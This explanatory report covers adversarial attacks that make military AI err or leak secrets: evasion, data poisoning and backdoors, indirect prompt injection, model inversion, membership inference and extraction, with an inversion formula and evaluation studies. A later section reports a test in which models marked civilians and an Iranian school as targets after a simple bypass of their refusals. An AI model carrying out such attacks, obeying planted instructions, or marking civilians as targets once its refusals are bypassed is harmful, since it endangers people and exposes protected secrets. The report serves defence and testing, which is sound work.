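# Adversarial attacks that make military AI systems leak sensitive information

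## How attackers make military AI err or reveal information

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make an AI model err or reveal information by manipulating its training data, its inputs or the queries it receives. In a military setting, an attack might hide a missile launcher from a drone's camera or extract a war plan from a chatbot that staff officers use for drafting. Because these attacks exploit the way a model learns its behaviour from data, they can succeed without the programming mistakes that ordinary hacking usually exploits, and often without a break-in.

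The US military now uses language models on a large scale. Oliverio (2026), in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, reported that on 31 August 2026 the Pentagon launched a version of OpenAI's chatbot on its GenAI.mil platform for work with controlled unclassified information, which is unclassified material that law or policy keeps from general release. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported the platform's weekly use. The military also uses language models for classified work, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a hurried change of supplier for that work.

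*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), shows how small changes to a picture can fool an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. The classifier first labelled a photograph of a university building as a castle, with 85.8 percent confidence. Lohn then altered many pixels by amounts a person would struggle to notice, and the classifier labelled the picture as a triceratops, with 99.9 percent confidence. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. Having an exact copy of the target classifier made the attack easier. Lohn compares this to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against similar drones.

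### Training, use and confidence scores

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters; large models have billions. During training, developers repeatedly feed the model examples, measure its error with a formula called the loss, and adjust the parameters to reduce the loss. In supervised learning, each example has a label with the right answer, such as "truck". After training, developers deploy the model, usually with its parameters frozen, and it receives inputs that were not in the training set.

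A hypothetical reconnaissance drone carries a vehicle recogniser. Its developers trained the model on labelled aerial photographs, some public and some from secret sources, to tell tanks, trucks, missile launchers and civilian vehicles apart. For each vehicle in view, the model gives every label a confidence score between 0 and 1, such as 0.94 for truck, 0.04 for launcher and 0.02 for the rest combined. An operator sees the top label and decides whether to look closer. The model's parameters are stored on the drone, which flies where an enemy can shoot it down.

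A high confidence score doesn't guarantee a correct label, because the model computes both from the same parameters, and an input that corrupts the label can corrupt the score too. In Lohn's example, the false label "triceratops" received a higher score than the correct label "castle" had. Scores can also leak information about the training data, because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on than about similar examples they weren't.

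### Language models, context and agents

Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller, more specialised set of examples so that it follows instructions or suits a particular job. When answering, the model uses its parameters and its context, which is the text it is given. The context contains standing instructions from the application's developer (the system prompt), the user's question, the conversation so far and any documents the software has added.

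Documents often reach a model through retrieval, in which software searches a store for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's context. The model can then answer from material it wasn't trained on. An AI agent can also take actions, such as reading files, sending messages or running programs. The model selects an action, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

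A model can hold sensitive information in its parameters or in its context. Training leaves traces of the data in the parameters, and the surest way to remove one record's influence is to retrain the model without it. Material in the context does not change the parameters, but it is available to the model word for word. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that a user can sometimes obtain the full text of a document the model was only meant to summarise, simply by asking for it.

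The second invented system is a headquarters assistant, a language model that runs on a headquarters' Secret network and can retrieve operation orders, intelligence summaries, supply reports and incoming mail. Officers ask it to find, compare and summarise these documents. It is also an agent, because it can send messages on their behalf. Its users are not all entitled to see the same documents, some of which come from allies and contractors. The chatbot on GenAI.mil is a similar real system, though it handles less sensitive information.

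### Making a system err

The work by Vassilev and colleagues is the current classification of these attacks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attacker strikes, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker can do and already knows. One goal is to break the system's integrity, so that it errs in the attacker's favour. Another is to break what security specialists traditionally call confidentiality, so that it reveals something. NIST files the revealing attacks under "privacy", following the habit of the research field, and includes secrets about the model itself. For a military owner, "confidentiality" is the plainer word. (The scheme also covers attacks that make a system unavailable and attacks that get round limits on its use.)

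In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input, such as an image or a painted surface, so that a trained model produces a wrong output. Whereas developers train the model by adjusting its parameters to lower the loss on fixed examples, the attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss, within some limit on how visible the change may be. An enemy might paint a pattern on a launcher's roof so that a vehicle recogniser labels the launcher a civilian lorry. This is harder than altering pixels because the painted pattern must keep working as distance, angle and light change.

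Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with training data so that the finished model misbehaves. If it misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears, researchers call this a backdoor. For example, if the vehicle recogniser's developers had used a public image collection, an enemy could have added photographs of trucks with a certain marking, labelled as ambulances. The model might then perform well in every routine test but fail on trucks with that marking. An attacker can poison data without breaking into the developer's computers. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Shaza Arif, writing for the Australian defence site The Forge in December 2025, raises the possibility of poisoned sonar models that confuse friendly and hostile ships.

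Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the model reads so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. A hidden line in a contractor's email stored at headquarters might make the assistant leave a warning out of its summary, which is an integrity failure, or forward an operation order to an outside address, which is a confidentiality failure. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks that users type in themselves.

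### Making a system reveal

Model inversion means reconstructing features of the training data from a model's answers or internal values. The attacker starts with a meaningless image and changes it little by little, keeping the changes that raise the model's confidence in a chosen label. With the vehicle recogniser and the label "launcher", the result might be a rough picture of the launcher as the training photographs showed it, which would hint at how much the drone's owner knows about a secret design. Vassilev and colleagues note that inversion produces images that resemble the training set but cannot directly recover the training images.

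In a membership inference attack, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can expose the source of military data, even though the attacker obtains no new records. Suppose the enemy tests the recogniser with an unpublished photograph from its own maintenance files. If the model's unusual confidence suggests that the photograph was in the training set, the enemy has good reason to look for a spy or a breach.

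A related attack, property inference, reveals characteristics of the training set as a whole. It might show what share of the photographs came from desert terrain, which could indicate where the owner expects to fight.

Model extraction means building a working copy of a model by querying it and training on its answers. NIST defines it more broadly, as any attack that obtains details of a model's design or parameters. If allied units could send images to the vehicle recogniser over a network, someone with an account could submit thousands, record the labels and scores, and train a second model to match them. Queries alone can't produce an exact copy, according to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, but a copy that performs about as well is enough for practising camouflage.

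*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, matches these attacks to NIST's identifiers, which are useful for looking up defences. The table lists the main ones.

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker needs | What goes wrong | NIST identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Control of an input | Error | NISTAML.022, .025 |
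| Data poisoning | Training | Control of some training data | Error | NISTAML.013 and related entries |
| Prompt injection | Deployment | Control of something the model reads | Error or leak | NISTAML.015 |
| Model inversion | Deployment | Queries, or the model itself | Leak about training data | NISTAML.032 |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Queries, and the record in question | Leak about training data | NISTAML.033 |
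| Model extraction | Deployment | Queries | Leak of the model | NISTAML.031 |

NIST's scheme is thorough but awkward to use. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that NIST gives poisoning of a model's parameters three identifiers, depending on the system and the goal, and lists the same attack as both indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs". Model inversion has no entry of its own and is listed under "reconstruction". A security officer who uses the identifiers as a checklist could count some risks twice.

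A checklist can also miss the way attacks combine. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes cases in which one attack makes another easier. Poisoning can make a model much more vulnerable to membership inference, and an extracted copy of the model helps attackers with both inversion and evasion. Sometimes one attack hinders another, as in one study where a backdoor made later extraction less effective. A vehicle recogniser that passes a separate test for each attack may still fail when two are used in sequence.

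### White-box and black-box access

An attacker's success depends heavily on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's internal values, including its parameters, and can calculate exactly how each change to an input will affect the output. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's answers. An enemy who captured a drone would have white-box access to the vehicle recogniser if they could get past the hardware's protections. An officer who types questions into the headquarters assistant has black-box access.

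Vassilev and colleagues define the white-box case more strictly, assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Few real attackers know that much, but testing under this assumption shows how a system holds up in the worst case. NIST calls everything in between "gray-box". For example, if the developers started from a design that anyone can download, an attacker might know the model's design but not its parameters.

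Black-box access is weaker but still dangerous. An attacker can estimate by trial and error which changes to an input move the answer in the desired direction, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent evasion techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also avoid querying the target by training a surrogate model, which is a copy or approximation of the target, and using white-box methods on it. The resulting inputs often fool the target too, because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories. Keeping the parameters secret therefore slows attackers and makes their work harder, but an owner should not count on it to stop them.

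### Clearances, compartments and Impact Levels

Whether an answer counts as a leak depends on who receives it. A clearance is a government's formal permission for a person to access secrets up to a certain level. The US levels, from lowest to highest, are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. To see a particular document, a person must also have a need to know, meaning that their job requires that information. Agencies put information on especially sensitive subjects into compartments, which are open only to people with a specific need to know the contents, however high their clearance. For example, a colonel with a Top Secret clearance who plans air transport has no right to read a compartment on submarine noise.

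The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets security requirements for Pentagon computing, assigns Impact Levels to cloud services, in which a provider runs the computers and the military uses them over a network. According to the short definitions that accompany DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, Level 2 is for information approved for public release and Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information. Level 5 is for controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work and for commanding forces. Level 6 is for classified information up to Secret.

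The scale stops at Secret. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) leaves missions above that level to other policies. An older edition, which circulates as Public Intelligence's *DoD Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide (SRG) Version 1* (2015), also excludes compartmented information.

The headquarters assistant could still reveal a secret to the wrong person, even with no outsider involved and no classification level exceeded. A Level 6 service may be authorised to hold its Secret documents, and every officer on the network may have a Secret clearance. But the assistant could retrieve a document that one officer needs and summarise it for another who has no need to know its contents.

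### Precision and recall

Many defences are detectors of some kind, and two figures describe how well a detector works. Precision is the share of alarms that are true. Recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. Suppose a filter screens 10,000 messages on their way to the headquarters assistant, and 100 of them contain planted instructions:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 80 | 20 |
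| Harmless message | 120 | 9,780 |

The filter raises 200 alarms and 80 are true, so its precision is 80 ÷ 200, or 40 percent. It catches 80 of the 100 attacks, so its recall is 80 percent. Its accuracy, the share of all messages it judges correctly, is 98.6 percent. A supplier might prefer to advertise that figure, even though a filter that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 99 percent.

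Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If only 10 messages in 10,000 were attacks, the same filter would catch 8 of them and raise about 121 false alarms, for a precision of about 6 percent. In a laboratory test where half the messages are attacks, its precision would be above 98 percent. Recall is 80 percent in all three cases. Anyone reading a supplier's test report should therefore ask what share of the test messages were attacks and recalculate the precision for the share expected in service.

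The same arithmetic applies to membership inference, where each claim that a record was in the training data counts as an alarm. An attacker who finds only a small share of the training records (low recall) can still do serious harm if most of the claims are correct (high precision). For example, the enemy with the maintenance photographs needs to correctly identify only one that was used in training.

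## Deciding what must stay secret and who could extract it

Protecting a military model starts with listing what it could reveal. Armed forces are used to doing this for documents, marking each page or paragraph with its classification, but a trained model is harder to mark. The vehicle recogniser's developers may have trained it on a thousand secret photographs, and its parameters depend on all of them even though the drone stores none of them as files. For each item on the list, the owner should write down what an enemy would do with the information and how long the force would need to make it worthless to them.

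### What the two systems could give away

The recogniser's training images show what the force has observed, and from where. For example, the secret photographs might show a launcher with its side panels off, which only someone inside the maintenance shed could have seen. If model inversion recovers even a rough picture of the exposed machinery, the enemy will start asking who was in the shed, and retraining the model won't protect that person.

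The class labels show what the force is looking for. They are usually a short list of names stored beside the parameters, so they are the easiest item to steal. If the list has separate entries for two launcher variants that the enemy thought looked identical from the air, the enemy learns that its disguise has failed. If a new vehicle has no label, the enemy learns that the drone probably can't identify it. Even if the developers replaced the names with numbers and kept the key at base, an enemy holding the model could run pictures of its own vehicles through it and see which number comes up.

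A decision boundary is where a small change to the input changes the model's top label. If a launcher under a net scores 0.48 for launcher and 0.47 for truck, it is close to the boundary, and a slightly thicker net would change the label to truck. Someone who knows the boundary therefore knows which disguises escape detection. Those disguises work against every drone that carries the same model, for as long as operators trust its labels. The owner can retrain the model, but the old disguises may fool the new one too, so the owner would have to test them again.

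With the headquarters assistant, users' questions can be as sensitive as the documents. An officer who asks for the load limits of three bridges, then for the river's depth in the second week of May, has revealed much of a plan before anyone has written it. These questions lose most of their value once the operation is over. Until then, they may sit in conversation histories, security logs and backups, often with weaker protection than the operation order. People also often disclose more to conversational software than to other people or questionnaires, according to research cited by Michael Aaron Cody in Foreign Policy in Focus' *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*.

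Retrieved documents are the easiest items to assess for sensitivity because someone has already classified them. The assistant's answers are harder to assess because a summary of four Secret documents has no marking of its own unless the software adds one. An officer may paste that summary into a message to someone who could not have opened the originals.

### Attackers by access

What an attacker can take depends on how close they can get. The table compares five kinds of access to the two systems.

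| Attacker | Vehicle recogniser | Headquarters assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy who can only watch | Sees which disguises the drone ignores | Sees almost nothing |
| Enemy with captured equipment | Gets the parameters, labels and any stored images | Gets whatever a captured laptop has saved, while the model stays on its server |
| Thief with a stolen account | Can query the model if the force offers it over a network | Gets what the account's owner may read, and past conversations |
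| Coalition partner or contractor | May have supplied training data, or hold a copy of the model | Can supply documents that the assistant will retrieve |
| Insider with a lower clearance | Sees labels and scores in normal work | Can ask about documents they may not open |

An enemy who can only watch the drone's behavior learns slowly. They can park a launcher under different nets and note which ones bring the drone back for a second look. Each trial gives only a yes or a no, which is sometimes misleading because the operator may ignore a correct alarm or act on other intelligence. Digital attacks that rely only on a model's answers can take hundreds of queries, and no army will expose a launcher to hostile drones that many times. A sensible enemy would train a surrogate model on public photographs, design disguises against it, and use field trials to check the best few.

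An enemy who captures the equipment avoids most of this work, and capture is likely over a long campaign. If each sortie has a 1 in 50 chance of leaving the enemy a readable drone, the chance of at least one recovery is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent, over 50 sorties and about 87 percent over 100. The recogniser's owner should therefore expect its labels and boundaries to stay secret only for a short time, and should think hard before training it on any photograph whose source must stay hidden for years.

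Partners and contractors have legitimate access, and their own security may be poor. An enemy who can't break into the headquarters might break into the company that maintains its trucks, then use that company's email to reach the assistant. Some attacks are pointless for partners and contractors themselves. For example, a contractor who collected the training photographs has no reason to reconstruct them by model inversion.

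The insider needs no technical skill. A logistics officer can ask the assistant why a certain port is closed in June, and if the answer comes from a compartment, the leak will look like routine work in the logs. This insider and the thief with a stolen account deserve attention first for the headquarters assistant, while the enemy with a captured drone is the first concern for the recogniser.

### Aggregation

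Individually harmless facts can become sensitive when combined, a problem known as aggregation. Aggregation makes any list of secrets incomplete, because a sensitive item may not exist until someone puts the facts together.

Suppose an enemy knows that a brigade will cross a river at one of eight places on one of ten days, which gives 80 possibilities. An engineering request for bridge sections mentions a length that fits only three of the crossings, leaving 30. A notice cancelling leave covers four of the ten days, leaving 12. A fuel delivery schedule then rules out one more crossing and two more days, leaving four possibilities. None of these documents mentions a crossing, and a clerk could reasonably mark each of them unclassified, but an enemy who has all three can work out where to put its artillery.

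The headquarters assistant can combine documents this way on request, since its job is to find and compare them. If the system checked only whether the user may open each document, it would allow access to all three. Training data can create the same problem. Foreign Policy in Focus reports that Pentagon officials have warned that a generative model could combine unclassified information from its training data and output classified information without anyone intending it.

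Scattered facts used to be partly protected because few analysts had the skill to combine them, and those analysts had to choose what to work on. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests in which models tried to locate people from fragments of information. On some military and intelligence tasks, the models did work that had previously required scarce, highly trained experts. An enemy with a large collection of dull documents can now have a model read all of them, so a force may need to review material that was once safe to release.

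### How much the US military has exposed

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its first model. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT arrived in August 2026, and that all three models had clearance for Impact Level 5. ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Anthropic's Claude is missing because the Pentagon refused the contract terms the company wanted against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

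Use has grown quickly. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI when the second Trump administration began. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) gives his count for the platform as 1.7 million users, with about 500,000 using it nearly every day. Graham reported more than 2 million users in a single week. Mazol's and Graham's figures can't both be current counts of the same thing, because a week's users can't outnumber all users to date. By either count, more than half of the eligible workforce has tried the platform.

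The military version of ChatGPT lets people store files and projects, and the Pentagon intends it for planning, policy, logistics and administration. This work produces the kinds of unclassified paperwork used in the river-crossing example. A stolen GenAI.mil account could therefore be more valuable than any one document in it.

Some of the platform's shortcomings also limit the harm an attacker could do. An official complained to Vincent in September that GenAI.mil had no interface for other programs and could not work inside an email inbox. The lack of an interface would make it harder for an attacker to send the thousands of automated queries required for model extraction, and a hostile email can't reach the model unless a user pastes it in. Officials want to remove these limits because they waste a great deal of staff time. The agents that staff have built on the platform already increase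 its exposure to attack.

Commercial models are also in classified systems, including Maven, the Palantir software that US forces use in operations. In May 2026 the War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, although DISA's published scale has no Level 7 and Breaking Defense (2026) calls it a semi-official term. Some of the companies were still finalising their contracts, so the announcement doesn't mean that all eight had models running on secret data that month. Mazol has since said that the models will spread to the Secret and Top Secret networks and to special access programs, which protect some of the department's most tightly restricted secrets.

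Another project would give AI a part in deciding what is secret. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), to begin within six months. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that ACME will become the single authoritative reference for the department's original classification decisions if the trial succeeds. These are the first rulings that a piece of information is secret, and until now specially designated officials have made them.

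The case for the trial is strong because hundreds of officials make these decisions with old software and high error rates, and the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce both under-classification, which exposes plans to an enemy, and over-classification, which keeps information from allies who need it. He worried that the system might also make mistakes faster, get information to partners with weak security sooner, and let an enemy piece together secrets from a larger flow of declassified material.

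ACME would also belong on its owner's list of assets, because records of what the department considers secret, and why, would show an enemy where to look. If a model recommends the markings, someone who learns its decision boundary could write a document that receives too low a marking. The model's error would then leak information without anyone having to extract it from the model. The Pentagon did not immediately say which models the trial would use.

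### Whether a model's refusals protect anything

The refusals trained into commercial language models may not stop them from giving secrets to the wrong person. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, a November 2026 study by the American model-evaluation company Vals AI, suggests caution, although it covers a different task. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov asked 14 commercial models from eight US and Chinese developers to identify military targets.

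The study had three parts. In the first, models marked targets in images from attack and observation drones. Most of the images were synthetic, including almost 200 views of an invented battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances. In the second, models surveyed a battlefield over a long session and reported whether people were visible. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and most models continued the task after seeing the casualties. The third part used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. A US strike on the school in February 2026 killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

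No developer's filter blocked any request, but the models' own responses varied much more. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the models identified targets when first asked, and almost all did after the researchers used a simple bypass. The table gives some of the results from *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) and *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026).

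| What the model did | Model | Plain request | With the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked at least one target in drone images | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |
| Marked the Minab school | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

The school figures come from 32 trials per condition, so small differences mean little. The gap between 69 and 72 percent is one trial, and even zero in 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 percent. The jumps for the OpenAI models are too large to be due to chance, and they show that a low score on plain requests is a poor predictor of a model's behaviour under pressure.

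Refusal rates also change between model versions. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, named at least one target in 6 percent of the satellite trials, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent, according to NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026). An owner who approved the older model partly for its refusals would have lost that protection with an update.

Vals AI did not measure how accurate the models would be in a real weapon, whether their choices complied with the law of armed conflict, or how they would perform in US military workflows, and it did not ask them to decide on strikes. It judged general-purpose models too slow and computationally demanding for live targeting, and was more worried that people would use them to label battlefield footage for training specialised systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were working on further safeguards.

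The study did not test whether models leak secrets, and a model might protect a compartment better than it protects a target list. But both kinds of refusal are learned in training, and a user can try to overcome them through prompting. Military versions may also refuse less to begin with. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents, released after a lawsuit, in which the Pentagon sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". An officer planning a strike has good reason to want a tool that rarely refuses, but the owner of the headquarters assistant should then assume that users can obtain anything in the model's context.

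### Whether ordinary spying is cheaper

An enemy may have easier ways to learn secrets than attacking a model, such as bribing a clerk, stealing a password or waiting for someone to be careless. Players of the online combat game War Thunder have repeatedly posted restricted military material on its forums to win arguments about weapons. In an essay for Foreign Policy in Focus, Cody uses this example to argue that the main danger of GenAI.mil comes from its users' habits and the growing number of credentials, stored projects and software connections.

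A thief with a colonel's password can often copy much of what the headquarters assistant holds directly from the document store. Using the assistant is faster, because it will find and summarise the important documents, but better account protection would stop the theft by either route. Model inversion also yields less than ordinary theft, because it produces only images that resemble the training photographs, while a spy at the contractor could copy the originals.

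Attacking the model can be easier than spying when the attacker already has the model or is allowed to use it. An enemy who has shot down a drone can study its recogniser at length, which takes less effort than placing a spy among the developers. The logistics officer with the wrong clearance only has to type a question. If the aim is to make a drone overlook a launcher, a stolen document helps only if it explains what the model misses. In a 2024 paper for the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that adversaries could easily game commercial AI tools adapted for military use, as Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* (2024) reported.

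It is hard to judge from public information how often enemies have done any of this. The Vals AI and Anthropic results come from tests, not from leaks from military systems. Foreign Policy in Focus says the GenAI.mil rollout has had no catastrophic breach so far, which does not rule out smaller ones. Extraction through a valid account can look like ordinary use, and a force that discovers it has good reason not to disclose it.

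## Testing whether a model reveals its training data

A model's owner may never learn that an enemy has extracted secrets from it, but can test for leaks by attacking the model first. For the vehicle recogniser, these tests would show whether an attacker could reconstruct what the secret photographs contained (model inversion) or confirm that a particular photograph was among them (membership inference). Researchers have published high success rates for both attacks, but later researchers have revised many of those rates downward, so an owner needs to know how a tester measured a success rate before acting on it.

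### Model inversion as a search

Suppose an enemy has the recogniser's parameters and wants a picture of whatever the model labels "launcher". A search over raw pixels for a high launcher score would probably produce an image that looks like static but scores 0.99. Developers train a recogniser only on photographs, so its scores for other images are close to arbitrary. Meaningless images vastly outnumber photographs, so an unrestricted search usually finds a meaningless image first.

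Modern attacks restrict the search to realistic pictures. The attacker takes public photographs of similar objects and trains a generator, a model that turns a short list of numbers, w, into a picture, G(w). The attacker then adjusts w instead of the pixels. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, write the objective as:

w* = arg min over w of [ −log P(y | G(w)) + λ · L_prior(w) ]

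P(y | G(w)) is the target model's confidence that the picture belongs to class y, here "launcher". The first term is small when that confidence is high. It is about 0.1 at a confidence of 0.9 and 4.6 at a confidence of 0.01. The second term penalizes pictures that don't resemble the public photographs, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The generator and the penalty together form a generative prior, which represents what the attacker knew before attacking the model.

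An attacker can reconstruct training images much more accurately with an image generator that has learned from similar pictures. In one attack on a model that recognises celebrities, 74 percent of the reconstructions resembled the right person when the generator had learned from the same collection of celebrity photographs as the model, compared with 48 percent when it had learned from a different collection. Another attack's success rate fell from 34 percent to under 2 percent when the generator had learned from faces in works of art. An owner should therefore test the model using a generator trained on the best public pictures an enemy could gather.

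The prior also makes the results harder to interpret. A generator trained on parade photographs can draw a convincing hatch without any information from the recogniser, so nobody looking at the reconstruction can tell whether the hatch came from a secret photograph or a parade. Even a perfect inversion shows only what the launchers in the training set have in common. Recovering an exact record is a different attack, and so is filling in a hidden detail of a known record. Kiribuchi and colleagues match all three to the same NIST identifier, so testers should write down which one they tried.

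### Inversions that only a model would recognise

Most inversion studies count successes with a second model, trained on the same private data as the target. Testers give this evaluation model each reconstruction and record a success if it picks the intended class. Ho and colleagues suspected that meaningless images that fool the target would often fool the evaluation model too, just as evasion images made on a surrogate model often work on the original.

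Researchers collected reconstructed faces that did not resemble the intended person. For comparison, they gave photographs of strangers random names from the private set. One evaluation model accepted 89 percent of the failed reconstructions as matches for their assigned names, but less than 1 percent of the strangers' photographs. The search had evidently added features to the failed images that models respond to but that are unrelated to the person's face.

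The team then rescored 27 attack set-ups with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model, which compared each reconstruction with four real photographs of the person. In one set-up, the success rate fell from 91 to 28 percent. No set-up reached 80 percent, although several had scored above 90 under the usual method. In the worst case, the usual method had passed 99 percent of the failed reconstructions. Gemini also wrongly accepted about 4 percent of pairs that showed different people, so a success rate of 2 percent is no evidence of a leak. A rate of 28 percent still indicates a serious leak if the class is a single person or a single secret vehicle.

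### The West Point test on military vehicles

Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, describe a test built for military use. The team came from the US Military Academy at West Point and Concurrent Technologies Corporation, a research contractor. They wanted to replace the slow, subjective process of having people inspect reconstructions. Their software inverts every class of a model many times and calculates four "losses", percentages that are higher when the leak is worse.

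- **Quality loss** is the share of reconstructions that an evaluation model assigns to the intended class. The testers train this model on data that does not overlap with the target's training data.
- **Feature loss** uses a vision-language model, which describes pictures in words. It writes a caption for each reconstruction, a text classifier guesses the class from the caption, and the loss is the share of correct guesses.
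- **Label loss** is how often a vision-language model matches the reconstructions of a class to the right name on a list.
- **Model stealing loss** measures how well reconstructions help a thief copy the model. The testers fine-tune the evaluation model on them and measure its accuracy on the target's own training data.

The overall score is the average of the four, weighted equally unless users change the weights. A score below 55 means low risk, 55 to 65 medium, and above 65 high.

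The team first tried the test on STL-10, a public collection of pictures in ten everyday classes, with three common model designs. VGG16 came out as high risk, MobileNetV2 as medium and ResNet50 as low. Making 100 reconstructions of each class instead of 10 hardly changed the scores. The team then switched to a different captioning model, with these results:

| Target model | Feature loss | Label loss | Overall score |
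|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 75.0 | 90.0 | 69.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 58.5 | 80.1 | 64.3 |
| ResNet50 | 51.0 | 69.8 | 55.9 |

ResNet50 now falls just inside the medium band, although its design has not changed. The order of the three designs stayed the same, so the test looks more useful for comparing models than for declaring one safe. The scores are also probably higher than they would be for a secret vehicle, because STL-10's pictures come from ImageNet, a public collection, and the generator was trained on ImageNet too, which gave the attacker an unusually good prior.

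Averaging the four measures can also hide a risk. The team ran a more laborious attack on VGG16 that tries to recover specific private images instead of a general picture of the class. It took two days in its most demanding configuration. It beat the simpler attack on quality loss and model stealing loss, but its lower label loss kept its overall score to 60.7, or medium risk. An owner worried about particular photographs has more reason to fear this attack, and should read the four measures separately.

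The military test used five classes: tanks, self-propelled artillery, air defence vehicles, and two families of Soviet-designed armoured vehicles, the BMP and BTR. The target was a VGG16 model that identified about 70 percent of its test pictures correctly. The team made 50 reconstructions per class, then repeated the experiment after tuning the generator and the vision-language models for military vehicles. The last column gives the calculated result if three of the measures were pure guesswork.

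| Measure | First run | After tuning | Guessing among five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature loss | 14.64 | 27.66 | 20 |
| Label loss | 25.84 | 33.18 | 20 |
| Quality loss | 100.00 | 97.00 | 100 (see below) |
| Model stealing loss | 23.28 | 26.33 | 20 |
| Overall score | 40.94 | 46.04 | 40 |

Quality loss is always close to 100 because the software saves only reconstructions that the target model assigns to the right class. Shumaker and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Ho's work to explain why quality loss doesn't measure what a picture looks like. With quality loss fixed at 100, a model that leaked nothing would still score about 40, and the first run scored 40.94. Without quality loss, the averages are 21 for the first run and 29 after tuning.

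The model stealing result is weaker than it looks. Fine-tuning the evaluation model on the reconstructions lowered its accuracy on test pictures from about 70 percent to about 25 percent, so an attacker would have had a more accurate model by skipping the fine-tuning.

The rise to 46.04 is hard to attribute to the target. To estimate the highest possible risk, the team tuned the generator and the vision-language models on the target's training photographs, which an enemy who already had them would have no reason to reconstruct. This tuning could have raised the score by making the generator better at drawing tanks and the captioner better at recognising them, even if the target leaked nothing more. One way to check would be to run the same tuned tools against a recogniser that was never trained on the photographs, and subtract its score from 46.04.

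The low scores don't show that the target model is safe, either. The vision-language model behind the label loss correctly classified only 11 percent of real military photographs before tuning and 36 percent after. Because it misclassifies most real photographs, its failure to identify a reconstruction is weak evidence that the reconstruction reveals nothing. Shumaker and colleagues also attribute the low scores partly to the target's poor accuracy, so a more accurate target might leak more.

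The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) recommends combining several measures because no single one establishes that an inversion has succeeded. For the vehicle recogniser, the owner could use an automated score to decide which of many models to examine first. Analysts who know the launcher's secret features could then look for them in reconstructions from two models, only one of which was trained on the secret photographs. The analysts would not know which model was which.

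### Membership inference as a likelihood-ratio test

Membership inference is easier to score because each answer is either right or wrong. High confidence alone is poor evidence that a photograph was in the training data, since any competent recogniser will be confident about a clear side view of a tank. The attacker needs to know how confident the model would have been if it had not been trained on that photograph.

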